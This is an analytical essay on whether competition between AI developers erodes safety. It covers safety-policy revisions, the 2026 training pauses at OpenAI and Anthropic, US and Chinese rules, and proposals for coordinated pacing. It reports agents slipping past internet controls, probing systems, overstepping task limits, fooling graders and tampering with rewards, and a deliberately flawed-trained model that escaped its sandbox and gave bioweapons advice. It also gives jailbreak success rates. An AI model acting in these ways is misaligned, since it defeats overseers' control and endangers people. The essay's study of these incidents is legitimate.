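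GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This has less to do with rivalry, although a pause is expensive partly because a company may lose customers and researchers to its competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was never as firm as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

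This is still the clearest written example of a company weakening a safety commitment and citing its rivals as the reason. It shows what Anthropic was willing to promise, but it doesn't show that the company skipped a test or released a model early.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the framework, a model with a "High" ability to help with severe harm, such as a biological attack, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" ability also needs them during development. Under the new clause, if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area".

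Before making such a change, OpenAI requires itself to rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain "more protective" than the competitor's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* repeats these conditions in its summary for the public. The clause still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

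The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the competitor becomes more careless. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of getting the help he needs from a competitor's unprotected model. If OpenAI removed its own safeguards, his chance could rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the competitor's model would help him only 20 percent of the time, removing OpenAI's safeguards could add up to 80 points. OpenAI's reasoning is sound for a single company, since safeguards on one model do little good if the attacker can use another model without them. But if several companies reasoned this way, each could conclude that its own safeguards hardly mattered.

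OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. Other signs of haste at the company are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The racing claim predicts shorter reviews, but OpenAI had also automated many of its tests, so the reviews were not necessarily worse. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that prepares for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

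### What the companies paused in 2026

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. Companies increasingly let models do things like run programs and search the web during this practice, so a model can do harm before its release.

On August 18, OpenAI described its first pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, it reported which work had resumed in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was then its next major model. Anthropic gave its own account on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

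| Company | What it paused or delayed | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | Flawed tasks and errors in training | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use the internet | Attack on Hugging Face in July | Resumed gradually over several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra had a critical hacking ability | Two weeks |
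| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two developments | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Astra's hacking ability | Several weeks, until early September |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Break-ins that it disclosed on July 30 | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | The same break-ins | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
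| OpenAI | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | An agent that got past internet controls | From September, with no end date |

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued during OpenAI's August pause. It also reports that the July attack hit four services besides Hugging Face.

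OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run got past the company's internet controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

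The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed that the company had held back the model and paused some internal training. OpenAI continued to release other models. Its *Safety* page lists a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and an announcement of GPT-6 Cyber on November 5.

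These pauses are evidence against a simple version of the racing claim, that no company can slow down while its rivals continue. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring now uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

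But both companies acted mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI admitted that before July it had not monitored all the training and research in which its models used tools. Nearly everything known about how long the pauses lasted and what they covered comes from the companies, which had reasons to reassure customers and governments.

### Whether haste caused the trouble

Anthropic's account gives unusually direct evidence that speed made its training less safe. By the spring of 2026 the company was creating reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and others were impossible to complete honestly. In some runs the company had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. In February it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool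 its graders.

During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks it was using and removed those tasks until it had fixed them. Slowing down therefore helped Anthropic catch faults it had missed at full speed. It still missed some, partly because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks.

Anthropic then tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own rewards, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment links flawed training to dangerous behavior, and the freeze links it to speed. It is unclear how much of the speed came from competition, because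 Anthropic didn't say that it was hurrying because of OpenAI or China, and a company without rivals might also create tasks too quickly.

The break-ins probably had other causes besides flawed training. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, an outside testing company had left the internet connected by mistake, and Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

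### Speed and safeguards in American policy

In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome. In September 2026, as Kumari reported, he rejected a slowdown because he did not want to lose the lead over China.

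When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he reduced safety rules and gave keeping the US lead as a reason, which supports the claim that racing weakens safety. But Trump opposes regulation in many industries where China is not close to overtaking the United States, so he might have revoked the order anyway. The order also mainly required companies to report their tests, so revoking it left the government less informed but did not stop anyone from testing.

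The Trump administration did not stop OpenAI from slowing down either. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). One might expect a president who believed that every week of the lead was vital to object.

### Rules and safeguards in China

China has stricter binding rules than the United States for AI services that the public uses. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services have had to prevent illegal content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks and calls for companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. The tests include at least 500 questions that a model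 should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

Much of this protects the Communist Party more than it protects people from dangerous AI. The first risks on the list include inciting people to overthrow the government and damaging the country's image. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. The American incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, so rules like these would not have covered them.

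Chinese regulators have also relaxed rules to help their companies. Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, only asked them to take steps to improve accuracy, and added language encouraging innovation. Competition with the United States may have contributed, but so may the government's wish for economic growth.

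Some Chinese developers have made voluntary safety promises. In May 2024 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined American and other companies in Seoul in promising not to develop or release a model if they could not keep severe risks below limits they had set. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge to test their models for dangers and maintain safety teams, though it was less specific about when a company should stop. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework, with "red lines" for developers not to cross.

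Independent tests have found weak safeguards in some Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent. Earlier that year, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on DeepSeek's R1, and it refused none of them. The same researchers also found weak safeguards in an American model. They got past those of a large open model from Meta 96 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for an OpenAI reasoning model. All of these models are now old, and the tests can't show whether DeepSeek neglected safeguards because it was racing or because it cared less about them.

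No leading Chinese company is publicly known to have joined the American pauses. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Singer attributes this partly to Chinese opposition to anything that looks like American containment. He thinks the government may change its mind if Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

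### Rivalry between companies and between countries

A company may rush a safety test because it fears a domestic competitor or a foreign one. The documents give some indication of which rivals matter most. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses refer to other AI developers in general, so an American competitor could trigger them as easily as a Chinese one, whereas Trump talks about China.

American companies also seem to have more to fear from domestic competitors than from Chinese ones. A two-week pause is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead over China, but half of a one-month lead over another American company. OpenAI and Anthropic paused anyway, but in the same summer and after similar incidents, so each probably lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone. Neither has said that they coordinated.

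Rivalry among American companies and rivalry between the United States and China call for different remedies. A law requiring the same precautions of every American developer could ease competition among them without China's consent, since none would lose customers to an American company that skipped those precautions. But the president opposes such limits partly because of China. Rivalry between the countries can therefore keep American companies racing each other, even if their staff never think about China when planning tests.

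### Whether anyone has spent a lead on caution

The theory that a lead improves safety depends on the leader using it to be more careful. Anthropic may have done this in April 2026, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. But it gave up more in sales than in technical progress, because it continued to develop stronger models and had Mythos 5 by the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large jump in hacking ability that April, so Anthropic may not have had much of a lead.

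OpenAI's delay of Astra fits the theory better because it slowed development as well as release. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test on which Mythos Preview had scored 57.2 percent, though OpenAI warned that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI was apparently well ahead in this skill and still took several extra weeks to add safeguards.

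The pauses may have helped make Astra safer. OpenAI built a simulation, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could hack the surrounding security systems instead of completing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI also credits the improvement to safety research that began long before the pauses, and Astra's successor reportedly did worse at staying within its limits.

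OpenAI cited the danger, not its lead, as its reason for slowing down, and it might have done the same if it had been level with its competitors. No government is known to have told its developers to slow down because the country was far enough ahead.

### Proposals for slowing down together

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, such as its own pauses, from pacing across the industry. By the end of August 2026 it was calling for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Altman agreed in September that companies needed to pace frontier development, according to the news agency ANI. A company gives up less by supporting a collective limit than by pausing alone, but these statements at least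 suggest that some people at these companies would prefer slower development.

Anton Leicht, Singer's coauthor, describes what a joint slowdown would require. Companies would have to agree on what to limit, which could be their models' abilities, the computing power they use, or the share of resources that goes into building new systems. They would also need a way to check each other, such as the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed. The government would have to remove legal obstacles and make the limits binding, because the risk could stay almost as high if one major company refused. Leicht doubts this will happen soon. Trump has shown no interest, Congress seems unlikely to act in time, and some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

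The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, proposed that the two governments start smaller. Two weeks before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share AI research. The incident channel that came out of the summit is a step in this direction.

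Critics of joint pacing object that neither country could tell whether the other was complying. The pauses of 2026 support this objection, because even Americans had to take OpenAI's word for when it stopped and resumed training, and Chinese officials have less reason to trust the company. Singer concedes that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

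One reply is to build better tools. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would then choose chips at random and repeat short parts of the recorded runs to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would not need to check many chips. If 5 percent of the chips in a data center had trained a secret model and left traces of it, a random check of 50 would find at least one of them with a probability of:

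1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

This method works only for chips inspectors know about, so smuggled chips and secret data centers would weaken it. China would also have to build the same feature into its own chips. And the method checks training, but much of the acceleration Amodei fears comes from AI agents doing research, and the chips running those agents may look from outside as if they are serving ordinary customers.

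Another reply is to begin with agreements that need little or no verification. If the two governments share research on preventing break-ins, for example, neither has to stop developing AI, so neither loses much if the other holds something back. Sharing research would not slow the race, but it could help officials and engineers agree on what a dangerous incident looks like. Each government could also first check its own companies, and later offer the other side the methods that worked without exposing secrets. To do this, the American government would have to start by requiring inspections at home, which Trump has so far been unwilling to do.
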